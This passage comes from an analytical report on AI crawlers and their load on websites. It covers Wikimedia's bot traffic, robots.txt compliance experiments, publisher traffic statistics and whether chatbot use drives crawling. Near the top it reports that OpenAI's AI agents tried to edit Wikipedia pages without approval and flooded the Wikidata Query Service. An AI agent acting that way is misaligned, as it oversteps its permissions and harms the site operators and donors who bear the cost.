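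The load has continued since. Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia by bots and other non-human visitors in 2025, or about 2,800 per second. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" in its draft plan for 2026–27.

In October 2026 the foundation blamed OpenAI. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports on the foundation's investigation into the company's AI agents, which had also tried to edit Wikipedia pages without approval. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026), the agents made millions of automated requests and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search a large database of facts. The foundation thinks this may have contributed to an outage in May 2026, when half of the outside queries to that service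 timed out and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old.

"May have" is probably the right wording for this claim. A few million page requests are not unusual for a site that gets about 240 million non-human views on an average day. The queries are a more plausible cause, since each one can make the server search a huge number of facts, but their effect would depend on how many arrived at once. It is also hard to say whether this load comes from collecting data or using models, because these were agents carrying out tasks rather than ordinary training crawlers, and a count of requests can't show whether a customer had set the tasks.

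### From a log entry to a company

A log entry normally records the time of a request, the internet address it came from, the page requested and the user agent given. To blame an AI company for an outage, an operator has to trace that entry to the company, and this can fail at several steps.

The user agent is the obvious first thing to check. If a request is labelled GPTBot and comes from one of the addresses OpenAI publishes for its crawlers, it almost certainly came from OpenAI. The label alone is much weaker evidence because, as Petrillo and Müller warn in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". More often, crawlers pretend to be ordinary browsers. On Code4Lib, a wiki for library programmers, one contributor describes bots that copy the user agents of real browsers and sometimes use a new address for every request.

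Weinberg's respondents generally thought that the bigger, better-known companies named their crawlers honestly. If they are right, a ranking of crawlers by name partly reflects how honest each company is, because a company that labels every request will rank at the top and disguised crawlers will be missing.

A crawler's IP addresses are another clue to who runs it. Some belong to a cloud provider such as Amazon or Alibaba, but these firms rent computers to thousands of customers, so the address shows only who owns the computer. KDE's traffic may have come from Alibaba's own AI teams or from a customer renting its machines. Other addresses belong to private homes. Residential proxy providers rent out household internet connections, and a crawler that uses them looks like thousands of people browsing from home. Some householders agree to this in return for a free app or a small payment, and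 others don't know it is happening.

Bots that pass as people can fool even a well-equipped operator. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* describes an apparent surge in human readers from Brazil in May 2025 that turned out to be bots. The Wikimedia Foundation had to reclassify several months of traffic, and the 8% fall in human pageviews it reported that October is based on the corrected count.

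An operator who identifies a crawler may still not know who wanted the data. A broker can scrape a site once and sell the copy to an AI company, a hedge fund and a university. The site's log won't record those sales or whether the text went into a model. Amell quotes James MacGregor, who runs research infrastructure for a network of Canadian libraries, as saying it can be "near-impossible" to prove that a given model has ingested a site's content.

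Many crawlers have nothing to do with the large AI companies. Dohe counts researchers, curious beginners and "after-school script hackers" among the thousands of new ones, and thinks many of them don't know the customs of polite crawling. MacGregor adds that anyone can now ask a chatbot to write a crawling script without knowing whether it will behave responsibly, so any overload it causes is partly a result of using a model. Firms that sell search-marketing data, such as Ahrefs and Semrush, run crawlers to find out which sites link to which. Weinberg's respondents also complained about search engines, some of which sent thousands of requests within minutes. One respondent's site failed when AI scrapers and search crawlers arrived together, and the respondent did not know how much each had contributed.

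Petrillo and Müller found that big companies don't always know about all their own crawling, and that several teams in one company may each take the same data. So a company that sincerely denies overloading a site could still be wrong.

Logs can therefore prove that a site was under strain, when it happened, which pages were involved and, for crawlers that identify themselves, which company was responsible. They can also give good reason to think that disguised traffic is automated, since people don't open every link on a page at the same moment. They rarely prove that the disguised traffic came from AI companies. Wikimedia's 65% covers all bots. Mueller and colleagues detected them by noticing that most of the expensive traffic did not run a page's code as a browser would, which doesn't show what the bots were for. *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*, from heise online, notes that the foundation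 did not say at the time who was running them.

Operators' figures also need checking for plausibility. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen who runs a database of academic literature reported over a million requests a second. That is more than a hundred times the traffic on one of Wikimedia's main programming interfaces, which a Wikipedia developer, commenting on Mueller and colleagues' article, put at 10,000 requests a second. A deliberate attack could produce that much traffic, but it seems more likely that the commenter meant "a million a day".

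### Are the sites partly to blame?

Some people who run websites doubt that AI companies are causing the load. One OSnews commenter pointed out that the articles about open-source projects assume the bots work for AI companies without identifying them. On his own sites, the known AI crawlers sent far less traffic than Google and Bing. He suspected that code-hosting software was generating endless links with slightly different settings and that careless crawlers were getting stuck following them, which would waste their owners' money too. His remedy was to remove the links.

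This is probably a large part of the explanation for why code-hosting sites and library catalogues suffer so much. It also fits the bug at Read the Docs. But it can't cover everything. The archive administrator quoted earlier had published a complete list of the archive's pages for crawlers to use, and they went on hammering the search page anyway, which the site's robots.txt asked them to avoid. (How often crawlers ignore such requests is a separate question that needs its own tests.)

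Wikimedia faced a similar criticism from HaeB, a longtime Wikipedia contributor. Anyone who wants Wikipedia's text can download it in bulk, which puts much less strain on the servers than millions of separate requests. But the image library, where Mueller and colleagues had reported the growth in bandwidth, had offered no public bulk download for over a decade. HaeB argued that the foundation was complaining about people who had no better method. Mueller conceded that bulk downloads could help developers and researchers, but said the foundation also saw scraping of material it already offered in bulk. She thought companies that scrape the whole web prefer one tool that works everywhere to a special arrangement with each site.

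Both can be right. A bulk download would remove some of the traffic and the excuse for scraping, but crawlers that never check for one would keep scraping.

Weinberg mentions some collections on machinery "so rickety that it regularly crashed" before any AI bots arrived, and others whose operators hardly noticed the bots because they had recently upgraded. An outage requires both a heavy crawler and a server that can't handle it. That gives operators a reason to fix what they can, but it seems unfair to expect a small museum to build for twenty times its normal traffic in case a crawler requests its whole collection at once.

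The timing is also evidence that the sites aren't mostly to blame. Dohe notes that libraries welcomed crawlers from Google, Microsoft and the Internet Archive for thirty years and benefited from them. Library catalogues had plenty of search links in those years too, so old software can't by itself explain why so many began to fail in 2024 and 2025. AI companies are the obvious suspects because their demand for text grew over that period, but it also became much easier for amateurs to write crawlers, and the logs of a site that went down don't usually show whether the crawlers came from AI companies or amateurs.

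## Checking whether a crawler obeyed a site's instructions

An operator who can't tell who caused an outage can often still check whether a crawler that identified itself fetched pages that the site's robots.txt disallowed.

### Testing one crawler

Suppose the gardening club wants to know whether GPTBot obeys it. The test has four steps, and each can miss something.

1. The club publishes a rule asking GPTBot to stay off the whole site. A mistake here can make a well-behaved crawler look disobedient. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found errors in the files of about 1% of the popular sites they studied, such as paths without the opening slash. Owners also refuse the wrong name. As Longpre, Mahari and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), 4.5% of websites refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not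 ClaudeBot.
2. The club looks in its log for GPTBot's request for robots.txt. If GPTBot never asked for the file, the lack of further visits may only mean that it wasn't interested in the site. If it did ask, the club still has to allow a day for any saved copy of the old file to expire.
3. The club looks for GPTBot's requests for any other page. Finding none shows only that GPTBot didn't fetch the pruning guide from the club. OpenAI could still get the text from Common Crawl, a data broker or a site that reposted it.
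4. The club compares the visitor's internet address with OpenAI's published list, to rule out an impostor. Some companies have no list. Of the 24 AI user agents that Liu and colleagues studied, 12 had none, including ClaudeBot at the time.

This test can't cover disguised crawlers, because the site owner has no name to put in the rule and no list to check. Compliance results therefore apply only to crawlers whose operators are willing to be identified.

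### An experiment with two websites

In an experiment presented at the 2025 ACM Internet Measurement Conference, Liu and colleagues from the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago built two small websites with basic text, images and links. In one site's robots.txt file, they used an asterisk to ask all crawlers to stay away. In the other's, they listed the AI crawlers they were refusing by name. They linked to both sites from pages they controlled so that crawlers would find them, and recorded every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

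Nine AI crawlers visited the sites without being prompted. Seven read robots.txt and did not crawl the sites: OpenAI's GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and the crawlers of Amazon, Apple, Meta and Common Crawl. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but crawled the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without requesting the file. That visit was odd because ChatGPT-User is supposed to visit only when a user asks it to, and the researchers had not asked.

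They also tested programs that fetch a page on request. In November 2024 they asked 5,000 of the most popular apps in ChatGPT's app store to open a page on their site, and found 23 crawlers run by outside developers. Only one read the site's robots.txt file and obeyed it. One had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, one usually didn't request it, and 20 never did. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed the file.

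Three of the 24 user agents are only labels that site owners can put in robots.txt, with no crawler behind them. Fewer than half of the 21 real crawlers visited, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rest would obey. The two sites also had almost nothing worth taking. A company might respect a refusal from an obscure test page but be more tempted to ignore one from a newspaper's archive.

In another experiment presented at the same conference, Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded which self-declared bots read them and complied. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, summarise the finding that compliance differed between kinds of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. This would be expected if crawler operators consider how much content they give up by obeying, since a ban from a whole site denies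 them far more than a ban from one folder. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, describe the AI bots in Kim and colleagues' experiment as moderately compliant and attribute some of the violations to impostors using other crawlers' names.

### What publishers' traffic shows

Figures from working websites look much worse. TollBit monitors bots for publishers and sells a paywall that charges bots for access. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that break a robots.txt rule at 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025 it was 30%, according to Digiday.

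TollBit earns money when publishers worry about bots, but its figures come from real publishers' traffic, which the two test sites lacked. A rising percentage of rule-breaking visits is hard to interpret, though. Suppose programs that never read robots.txt make half of all AI visits, and site owners bar AI crawlers from 10% of pages. Then 5% of visits break a rule. If owners extend the ban to 40% of pages, 20% of visits break a rule, although no crawler has changed its behaviour.

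This can't explain the whole rise. TollBit's figure grew ninefold in a year, but so many news sites were already refusing crawlers that the number of refusals could not have grown ninefold too. A change in the kind of visitor probably explains much of the rest. Digiday reports that ChatGPT was the worst offender at the end of 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetcher had obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues asked it to open a page, but OpenAI now warns that robots.txt may not apply to it. If a company decides that its fetchers are exempt, visits that used to count as compliant become violations. Publishers may still see this as disobedience, but it is a different act from a training crawler ignoring a refusal.

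TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026 separate the two better. PPC Land (2026) reports that roughly 15% of identified page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites. This figure excludes training crawlers, so it can't be compared with the earlier 30%.

### How many sites refuse AI crawlers

Longpre and colleagues documented the first wave of refusals using monthly snapshots of robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. The snapshots covered the largest sources of three training sets and a random sample of 10,000 other sites. They counted a site's text as restricted if its owner asked at least one of seven organisations' crawlers to stay away completely. News publishers added restrictions fastest. Among the largest sources, nearly 45% of the text from news sites was restricted by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier.

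Robots.txt understates site owners' objections to crawling, because many state their refusal in their terms of service instead. About 45% of the text in C4, one of the three training sets, came from sites whose terms restricted crawling, and Longpre and colleagues say most crawlers ignore such terms. A crawler can therefore pass the club's four-step test and still violate a site's terms.

They forecast that another 2 to 4% of all the text would be restricted by April 2025. Liu and colleagues found a less steady trend among the very largest sites, where refusals levelled off in 2024 and then fell slightly. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their rules against GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

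Later counts differ mainly because researchers counted different sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 news sites that a fact-checking organisation rates as reliable with 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers the home pages of the world's most visited sites, each checked once in October 2025. Mehri and colleagues randomly sampled 600 software and finance start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator and read the files of the 569 whose sites returned a usable response. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025) surveys the web much more broadly. SEOmator, which sells search-marketing tools, uses scans by Cloudflare in its *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026).

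| Source | Sites | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news | 2025 | 60.0% refuse an AI crawler |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Misinformation | 2025 | 9.1% refuse an AI crawler |
| Zyte | Most visited | October 2025 | 12.7% refuse an AI crawler by name |
| HTTP Archive | The wider web | 2025 | Under 5% mention GPTBot at all |
| Mehri and colleagues | Start-ups | October 2026 | 3.2% refuse a training crawler |
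| SEOmator | 4,468 sites with a robots.txt file | November 2026 | 21.5% refuse GPTBot |

Even among the most visited sites, the share that refuses AI crawlers depends on what the site sells. Zyte found that 64% of newspapers refused an AI crawler by name, but no market research firms did. Only 0.5% of start-ups refused an AI search crawler, which makes sense because start-ups want people to find them. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of brands' visibility in AI answers, say their results don't apply to publishers or the wider web.

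The figure in SEOmator's report had been 12.8% eight weeks earlier. That is a fast change if site owners were editing their files one at a time. Some of it may come from a company changing many customers' files at once, though the scan can't show this.

Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* gives a much higher figure than the table, 39.9%, because it adds the 12.7% to a further 27.2% of sites that it says refuse all bots with the asterisk. But Zyte also found a rule closing the whole site in only 1.4% of cases, and Liu and colleagues found a rule refusing every crawler on fewer than 2% of popular sites. Zyte most likely counted any asterisk rule that closes some part of a site. If so, it would count the gardening club's file as refusing all bots just because it closes the drafts folder to them. Replacing the 27.2% with 1.4% gives about 14%, or one site in seven. Zyte sells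 tools for scraping sites that try to prevent it, so it benefits from the impression that the web is closing.

### Owners who said nothing

In most of these counts, most sites have no rule about AI. Liu and colleagues' survey of 203 artists who share work online suggests that the lack of a rule doesn't mean permission. Over 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained the file to those who hadn't, 75% of those who understood it said they would probably use it. Of the 38 artists who already knew about it and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how.

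The sample leans towards artists who already worry about AI. The researchers recruited through artists' networks, and about 59% of respondents used Glaze, a tool for protecting art from AI that one of the researchers helped create. The share who want to block crawlers is probably lower among artists in general. But sampling bias can't easily explain why so many of the artists who want to block crawlers haven't done so.

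Part of the reason is that many artists have no control over the file. Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. More than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services, and only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly. None of the paid Wix customers in the sample had done so, and the researchers themselves found the controls confusing. Squarespace offered a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 artists in the sample had turned it on. Carbonmade refused two AI crawlers for every customer by default, so an artist's robots.txt may reflect the hosting company's choice.

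Other owners block crawlers without listing them in robots.txt. Liu and colleagues visited 10,000 popular sites, once as an ordinary browser and again under two names associated with Anthropic. About 14% blocked the visits under Anthropic's names, and only 2% of those sites also had a rule against those names in robots.txt. So the counts in the table miss owners who blocked a crawler instead of adding a rule against it.

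### Why both sides can point to evidence

Those who trust the companies can cite the seven crawlers that obeyed, and operators can cite logs full of forbidden requests, but the two kinds of evidence seldom cover the same programs. Experiments give each named crawler one result, while operators count requests, so one disobedient crawler can matter more in their logs than seven obedient ones if it sends enough requests. Operators also see unidentified traffic, which an experiment can't attribute to anyone. The archive administrator could be right that bots kept requesting a search page disallowed by the site's robots.txt, even if GPTBot never broke a rule there.

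### Bad conduct or a built-in incentive?

If crawlers ignore sites' instructions because some companies behave badly, better behaviour by those companies would end the problem without changing the models. But if the industry rewards disobedience, getting one company to comply may shift the scraping to another.

The seven obedient crawlers are good evidence that crawlers don't need to disobey. OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance have much the same incentive to collect training text, but only ByteDance's crawler took the forbidden pages, so the incentive alone can't explain disobedience. Most of the app-store crawlers look like cases of neglect, because a developer whose crawler never requests robots.txt hasn't considered the owner's wishes. OpenAI could have required every app in its store to read the file.

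Evidence that a crawler obeys a site's instructions now does not show what the company collected earlier. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, after it had released ChatGPT. Site owners could not refuse the crawler by name before then, so a company that obeys now may already have the text that owners are trying to withhold.

There is also good reason to think companies have an incentive to hide their crawlers. The crawlers that site owners refuse are mostly ones they have heard of. Longpre and colleagues found that sites supplying 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources refused OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 4.9% for Cohere, a smaller developer, and 4.1% for Meta. A company that names its crawler and publishes its IP addresses is easier to refuse than one that hides.

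Obeying these instructions can also lower the quality of the text a crawler collects. In Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample, more than half of the reputable sites refuse GPTBot, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites do. Misinformation sites made up 17% of the working sites (672 of 3,971). If a crawler obeyed refusals from half of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file and 5% of the misinformation sites with one, misinformation sites would make up about 27% of the sites still open to it (647 of 2,356). The sample doesn't represent the whole web, and developers filter what they collect, but filtering can't add reporting they never collected. A company can get that reporting by paying for a licence, as OpenAI has done with several publishers, but smaller developers may not be able to afford one.

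The incentive seems to matter most where nobody can identify the crawler's operator. OpenAI and Anthropic have to consider customers, publishing partners and lawsuits, though whether ignoring a refusal is unlawful is partly a question of copyright law. An anonymous broker using household internet connections has much less to lose and can sell the text to companies whose own crawlers obey. If named crawlers behaved better, that would help site owners who have refused them, but it would do little about the unnamed traffic unless the companies also stopped buying the text that unnamed crawlers collect.

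## Working out how much crawling the use of a model causes

Even if every crawler obeyed every refusal, growing use of chatbots could still increase automated requests to websites in two ways. Directly, a program fetches pages within seconds to answer a user's question. Indirectly, the money and attention that users bring lead a company to train another model and crawl the web again for text. Site operators can count much of the direct traffic in their logs. The indirect traffic is much harder to measure because it depends on companies' budgets.

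### What happens after someone asks a question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which apple varieties resist scab, and the chatbot uses retrieval to answer. Its software turns the question into one or more searches and looks them up in an index that a search crawler built earlier. It picks a few results, requests those pages from the sites' servers and gives the text to the model. The model may then request another search, which repeats the process. Several gardening sites may each have sent a page or two for a single answer.

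Some questions need no new request because companies temporarily keep copies of pages. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) describes tests in which Gemini reused a stored page for 15 minutes and ChatGPT for 30 minutes, while Claude was still using its copy when the test ended after 16 days. If a company uses one copy for all its users, a hundred people who ask about scab within the same 15 minutes cause one request to the site.

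Agents that carry out tasks, such as booking a table, often make more requests because they operate a whole web browser, which can load scripts and images as well as text. Their requests are also harder to identify. Some AI developers rent browsers that run in data centres and look like ordinary visitors. Perplexity's Comet browser appears to work from the user's own computer, so sites log its visits as coming from Chrome on a home connection. Counts of traffic by purpose therefore miss some of the requests that come from using models.

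Some requests also replace visits that people would have made themselves. Somebody who asks a chatbot about scab might otherwise have opened the gardening club's page, and their browser would have requested its images and stylesheets too. TollBit's figures suggest that this could be happening. Human visits to its publishers fell by 9.4% between the first and second quarters of 2025, while AI visitors rose from one in 200 to one in 50. But the fall in human visits was much larger than the rise in AI visits. Of every 1,000 visits at the start, roughly 94 human ones disappeared and only about 13 AI ones were added. The other lost readers may have got their answers without any page being fetched, or stayed away for reasons unrelated to AI. The total number of visits that TollBit could detect fell.

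### Traffic by purpose

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, sorts AI crawlers' requests by purpose. Its categories include training, search and "user action", which covers visits in response to a particular prompt, such as a request to look up flights. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) compares the categories' shares over a year.

| Purpose | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
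|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.8% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| Mixed purposes | 55.6% | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| Search | 1.3% | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| User action | 1.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

In the latest quarter, training crawlers made about 13 requests for every one that a user prompted. Training's share of requests grew over the year, but only because the share from mixed-purpose crawlers, such as Google's, shrank. Among crawlers with a single declared purpose, training's share fell from 93% to 80%, with search and user action making up the rest. In an older Cloudflare series, cited by Chowdhury, training's share rose from 72% in July 2024 to 79% in July 2025, but that series counted a different set of crawlers, so the two can't be combined.

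Traffic caused by the use of models has grown quickly, but from almost nothing. Search Engine Land's *Googlebot dominates web crawling in 2025 as AI bots surge* reports that user-action crawling grew more than fifteenfold in a year, and Fortune (2026) cites a 7,851% rise in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms. After this growth, user-action crawling was still under 4% of the requests in Cloudflare's table.

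Publishers see a very different mix. In the first quarter of 2025, TollBit found that retrieval bots made more requests than training crawlers across its network, and in the second quarter they made almost five times as many on national news sites. According to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, TollBit then saw training crawls fall by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters while retrieval rose by around 33%. One would expect more retrieval for news, since a model's weights don't contain this morning's headlines. The mix falls in between on the 5,000 or so websites in Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, with about three training requests for every fetch by an AI assistant.

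All these figures come from companies that sell products to site owners worried about bots. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking or charging crawlers, and TollBit sells a paywall and licences for retrieval. HUMAN Security and Akamai sell protection against bots. HUMAN Security, the source of Fortune's figures, puts training at 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, a shrinking share. Akamai's *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025* (2025) puts training bots above 75% of the AI bot activity the company detected. All four companies gain if the total looks alarming, but it's less clear what Cloudflare would gain from a particular split between training and retrieval. TollBit has more of a stake in the split, because publishers who think retrieval is growing have a reason to buy its licences. Still, differences in the kinds of site measured probably explain most of the disagreement.

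OpenAI's traffic has shifted the most from training towards search and user requests. SEOmator reports that these requests made up 48% of the traffic from GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User in November 2026, up from 19% in January. A program listed as "ChatGPT agent" made 57.5% of all requests from OpenAI's bots in November, so GPTBot, which collects training text, made at most about 22%. OpenAI therefore now sends more requests to serve its users, or to index pages for them, than to collect text for training.

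Such figures can mislead when the programs included in the data change. In the same report, OpenAI's share of all bot traffic rose from 4.7% in September to 12.0% in November, but Cloudflare's monthly data had only begun listing ChatGPT agent again in October. Without that program, the November share would have been about 5.1%.

### ChatGPT's fetcher and the sites that refused it

OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates each visit. The warning is fairly new. OpenAI revised its documentation on 9 December 2025, and PPC Land reports that the previous version applied robots.txt tags to all three of the company's programs, while the new one names only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot. ChatGPT was the worst offender in TollBit's figures for the last quarter of 2025. Only three weeks of that quarter remained after the revision, so ChatGPT-User had probably stopped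 obeying robots.txt before the documentation changed.

TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, published that August, covers sites that had refused a fetcher by name. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it. Bytespider and Youbot had similar rates, but ChatGPT-User did this on the most sites. Sites also refuse it more often than any other fetcher. Only 9% of European sites refuse Claude-User, so it has fewer chances to break a rule. A low count for a newer fetcher may only mean that few site owners have heard of it.

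Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц*, an article on a Russian technology site, describes the 54% figure for ChatGPT-User as a share of recorded cases. That would be a different and more serious finding than a share of sites, because a program can reach half the sites that refuse it while making only a few forbidden requests at each. Search Engine Journal's account is safer to use, since Darth Sahara relied on another site's summary. Darth Sahara also usefully cautions that TollBit's method can't rule out impostors using ChatGPT-User's name.

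Known Agents reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time. The figure covers search engines and many other kinds of bot, so it is weak evidence of how any one fetcher behaves. Known Agents also has a commercial interest in high compliance because it sells automatic robots.txt files, whereas TollBit sells a paywall that is worth more if bots ignore robots.txt.

### A person browsing or a bot crawling?

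OpenAI, Perplexity and Google argue that fetching a page for a user is more like browsing than crawling. Google put this in writing in March 2026, when it added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers. The argument is strongest when someone pastes the address of the club's pruning guide into a chatbot and asks for a summary. That person has chosen the page and could have opened it in a browser. If robots.txt applied here, a site's owner could decide which software a reader may use to read a public page.

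Anthropic disagrees, at least in practice, since all three of its programs obey robots.txt. Cloudflare (2026) also treats these visits as automated. It puts chat fetchers in a category called Agent, and since 15 September its default settings for new sites have blocked that category on pages with adverts. According to PPC Land, the reasoning is that an advert is a sign that the owner wanted a person to visit the page and see it. That isn't decisive, because many people use ad blockers and aren't considered bots.

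A better argument against the companies is that most people who ask about apple scab don't name a page, so the company's software chooses which sites to visit. It may open more sites than a person would and may keep the text to answer someone else, which makes it hard to call this one person's browsing. Chowdhury's proposed system distinguishes a "service-operated" agent, which fetches pages for an answer engine, from a "user-delegated" agent, which acts for a particular person and should inherit what that person is entitled to, such as a newspaper subscription. OpenAI's documentation gives ChatGPT-User as the name for both kinds of fetch, so a site owner can't use robots.txt to admit one and refuse the other.

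The dispute matters for deciding whether the fetcher should obey a refusal, but it makes no difference to the cause. Nobody would have requested the page at that moment if the user hadn't asked. In fact, a company that says the visit is the user's own act has conceded that using its chatbot sends requests to websites. (Whether retrieval infringes copyright is a separate question.)

### A worked example

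Imagine a cookery site with 10,000 pages. Three companies' training crawlers each copy all of it four times a year:

10,000 pages × 3 crawlers × 4 copies = 120,000 requests a year

Chatbots also visit the site to answer questions. If each question that leads to the site makes a chatbot fetch two pages, and no stored copies are available, then *q* such questions a day cause 2 × 365 × *q* = 730*q* requests a year. Use causes more requests than training when 730*q* is more than 120,000, which takes at least 165 questions a day.

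| Questions a day | Requests a year from use | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9,490 | 8% |
| 50 | 36,500 | 30% |
| 165 | 120,450 | Just over 100% |
| 822 | 600,060 | 500% |

The top row is roughly where the site would be with the mix in Cloudflare's latest figures, and the bottom row is where it would be with TollBit's ratio for national news.

The threshold depends heavily on how often companies crawl. If one company copied the site once a year, 14 questions a day would be enough for use to cause more crawling than training. If ten companies copied it every month, it would take 1,644. Stored copies also raise the threshold. If every question came through one chatbot and concerned the same recipe, and the company reused its copy for 30 minutes, it would need at most 48 fetches a day, or 17,520 a year, however many people asked. Use would then never cause more crawling than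 training. Stored copies make little difference if the questions are spread over thousands of recipes.

The same number of requests doesn't always put the same strain on a server, either. At the threshold, the chatbots request a page about every four and a half minutes on average, which would strain hardly any server. A training crawler that sends ten requests a second gets through the whole site in 17 minutes and could knock it offline. TollBit found that training crawlers work in bursts followed by quiet periods. Questions to chatbots can bunch together too, for instance when a recipe goes viral, but then they mostly concern one page that the server has just sent.

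### Does use pay for more crawling?

Using a model causes crawling by the indirect route only if the use brings in money, the money pays for more training than would otherwise happen, and the extra training leads to extra crawling.

There is little doubt that the use of a model brings in revenue. Subscribers pay directly, and OpenAI's documentation describes a program that checks web pages submitted as adverts on ChatGPT, so users who pay nothing can bring in revenue too. There is also some evidence that training leads to crawling. TollBit thinks the bursts of crawler activity, including a particularly heavy one from GPTBot between late May and the end of June 2025, probably came from the need to gather text for particular training runs. TollBit infers this from the timing, since it can't see the companies' schedules.

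The step from money to extra training and crawling is the weak point, because there doesn't seem to be any published measurement of how much more a company crawls when its revenue or number of users goes up. Measuring this would require companies to release their crawling budgets, or a case where use of one company's models changed sharply for reasons unrelated to its plans for new ones.

After Google extended AI Overviews to more than 100 countries in October 2024, its crawler's daily requests to TollBit's publishers rose by 34.8%. TollBit takes this as strong evidence that Google fetches pages in real time for these features, which would mean that their use directly caused the increase. The evidence is weak, however, because TollBit's chart starts on 28 October, eight days before the American presidential election, a period when news sites publish much more for search engines to index.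 Without a comparison group, it's impossible to tell how much of the rise came from AI Overviews.

Other figures suggest any link between use and training crawls is loose. On TollBit's network, training crawls fell during 2025 while retrieval grew. If more use led quickly to more training crawls, both should have risen. Companies also differ widely. In July 2025, according to Chowdhury, Anthropic's crawlers requested 38,000 pages for each visitor the company sent to a website, and OpenAI's about 1,100. Visitors sent are a poor measure of use, but it's hard to believe Claude's users clicked links 35 times less often than ChatGPT's. How a company chose to collect data probably mattered more than how many people used its chatbot.

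A company needs one copy of a page to train a model, whether the model will have a million users or a hundred million. Use as a whole may keep the industry crawling, since few companies would go on training models that nobody wanted, but doubling the number of users need not double the crawling. Crawling for search depends more directly on use, because a company has little reason to maintain an index if nobody searches with its chatbot. Even so, one more search doesn't make the crawler revisit any pages.

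Use could still have a strong indirect effect on crawling. A rise in use this year might pay for a model that a company trains next year. Publishers were also blocking more bots during 2025, which could have reduced the number of training crawls they saw. Companies may also get their text by other means. Akamai argues that when sites block AI bots, the demand often moves to scrapers that evade detection, which it says now produce nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots. Akamai can't show how many of those scrapers work for AI companies.

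Cloudflare's ratio gives a rough idea of the range. If use caused none of the training crawling, each page that a chatbot fetched for a user would count as one request. If use caused all of it, each fetch would bring about 13 training requests with it, making 14 in total. The evidence doesn't settle where between 1 and 14 the true figure lies. (Whether one person's tiny share of this matters morally is a separate question from its size.)

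### A model with no connection

Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them offline on a laptop directly causes no crawling, because the direct load on websites comes from retrieval, a feature that a company adds to a model.

| How someone uses a model | Pages fetched to answer | Money to the model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Paid chatbot with web search on | Yes | Yes |
| Paid chatbot with web search off | No | Yes |
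| Free download with a search tool | Yes | Little or none |
| Free download run offline | No | Little or none |

People who worry only about the server load from their own questions can therefore turn off web search and keep their subscription, but those who object to paying for the next round of crawling would also have to cancel it.

Running a free model offline can still lead to crawling indirectly. A company may give away weights to win customers for its paid services, and a large number of downloads might encourage it to train a successor. The model's training text also stops at a certain date, so someone who wants to know about this year's new apple varieties will eventually need either a newer model, trained on newly gathered pages, or a search tool. If they connect the laptop to a search tool, their own computer may request the club's page, and nothing in the log would distinguish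 that request from a reader's.

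## Finding out whether a good model can be built without unwanted scraping

Someone who runs a downloaded model offline sends no requests to any website, but whoever built the model still had to get its training text. Scraping and use are separable in the technical sense if the builder could have done this without taking text from people who objected. AI companies have argued that this is unrealistic because the leading models need so much text, and researchers have since trained models to test this claim.

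### The claim of necessity

In 2023 a committee of the UK House of Lords asked what options there were for building models without copyrighted data. OpenAI gave the best-known answer in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated 5 December 2023, saying it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It explained that copyright covers almost everything people write, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of code. It added that training only on books and drawings from more than a century ago "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs.

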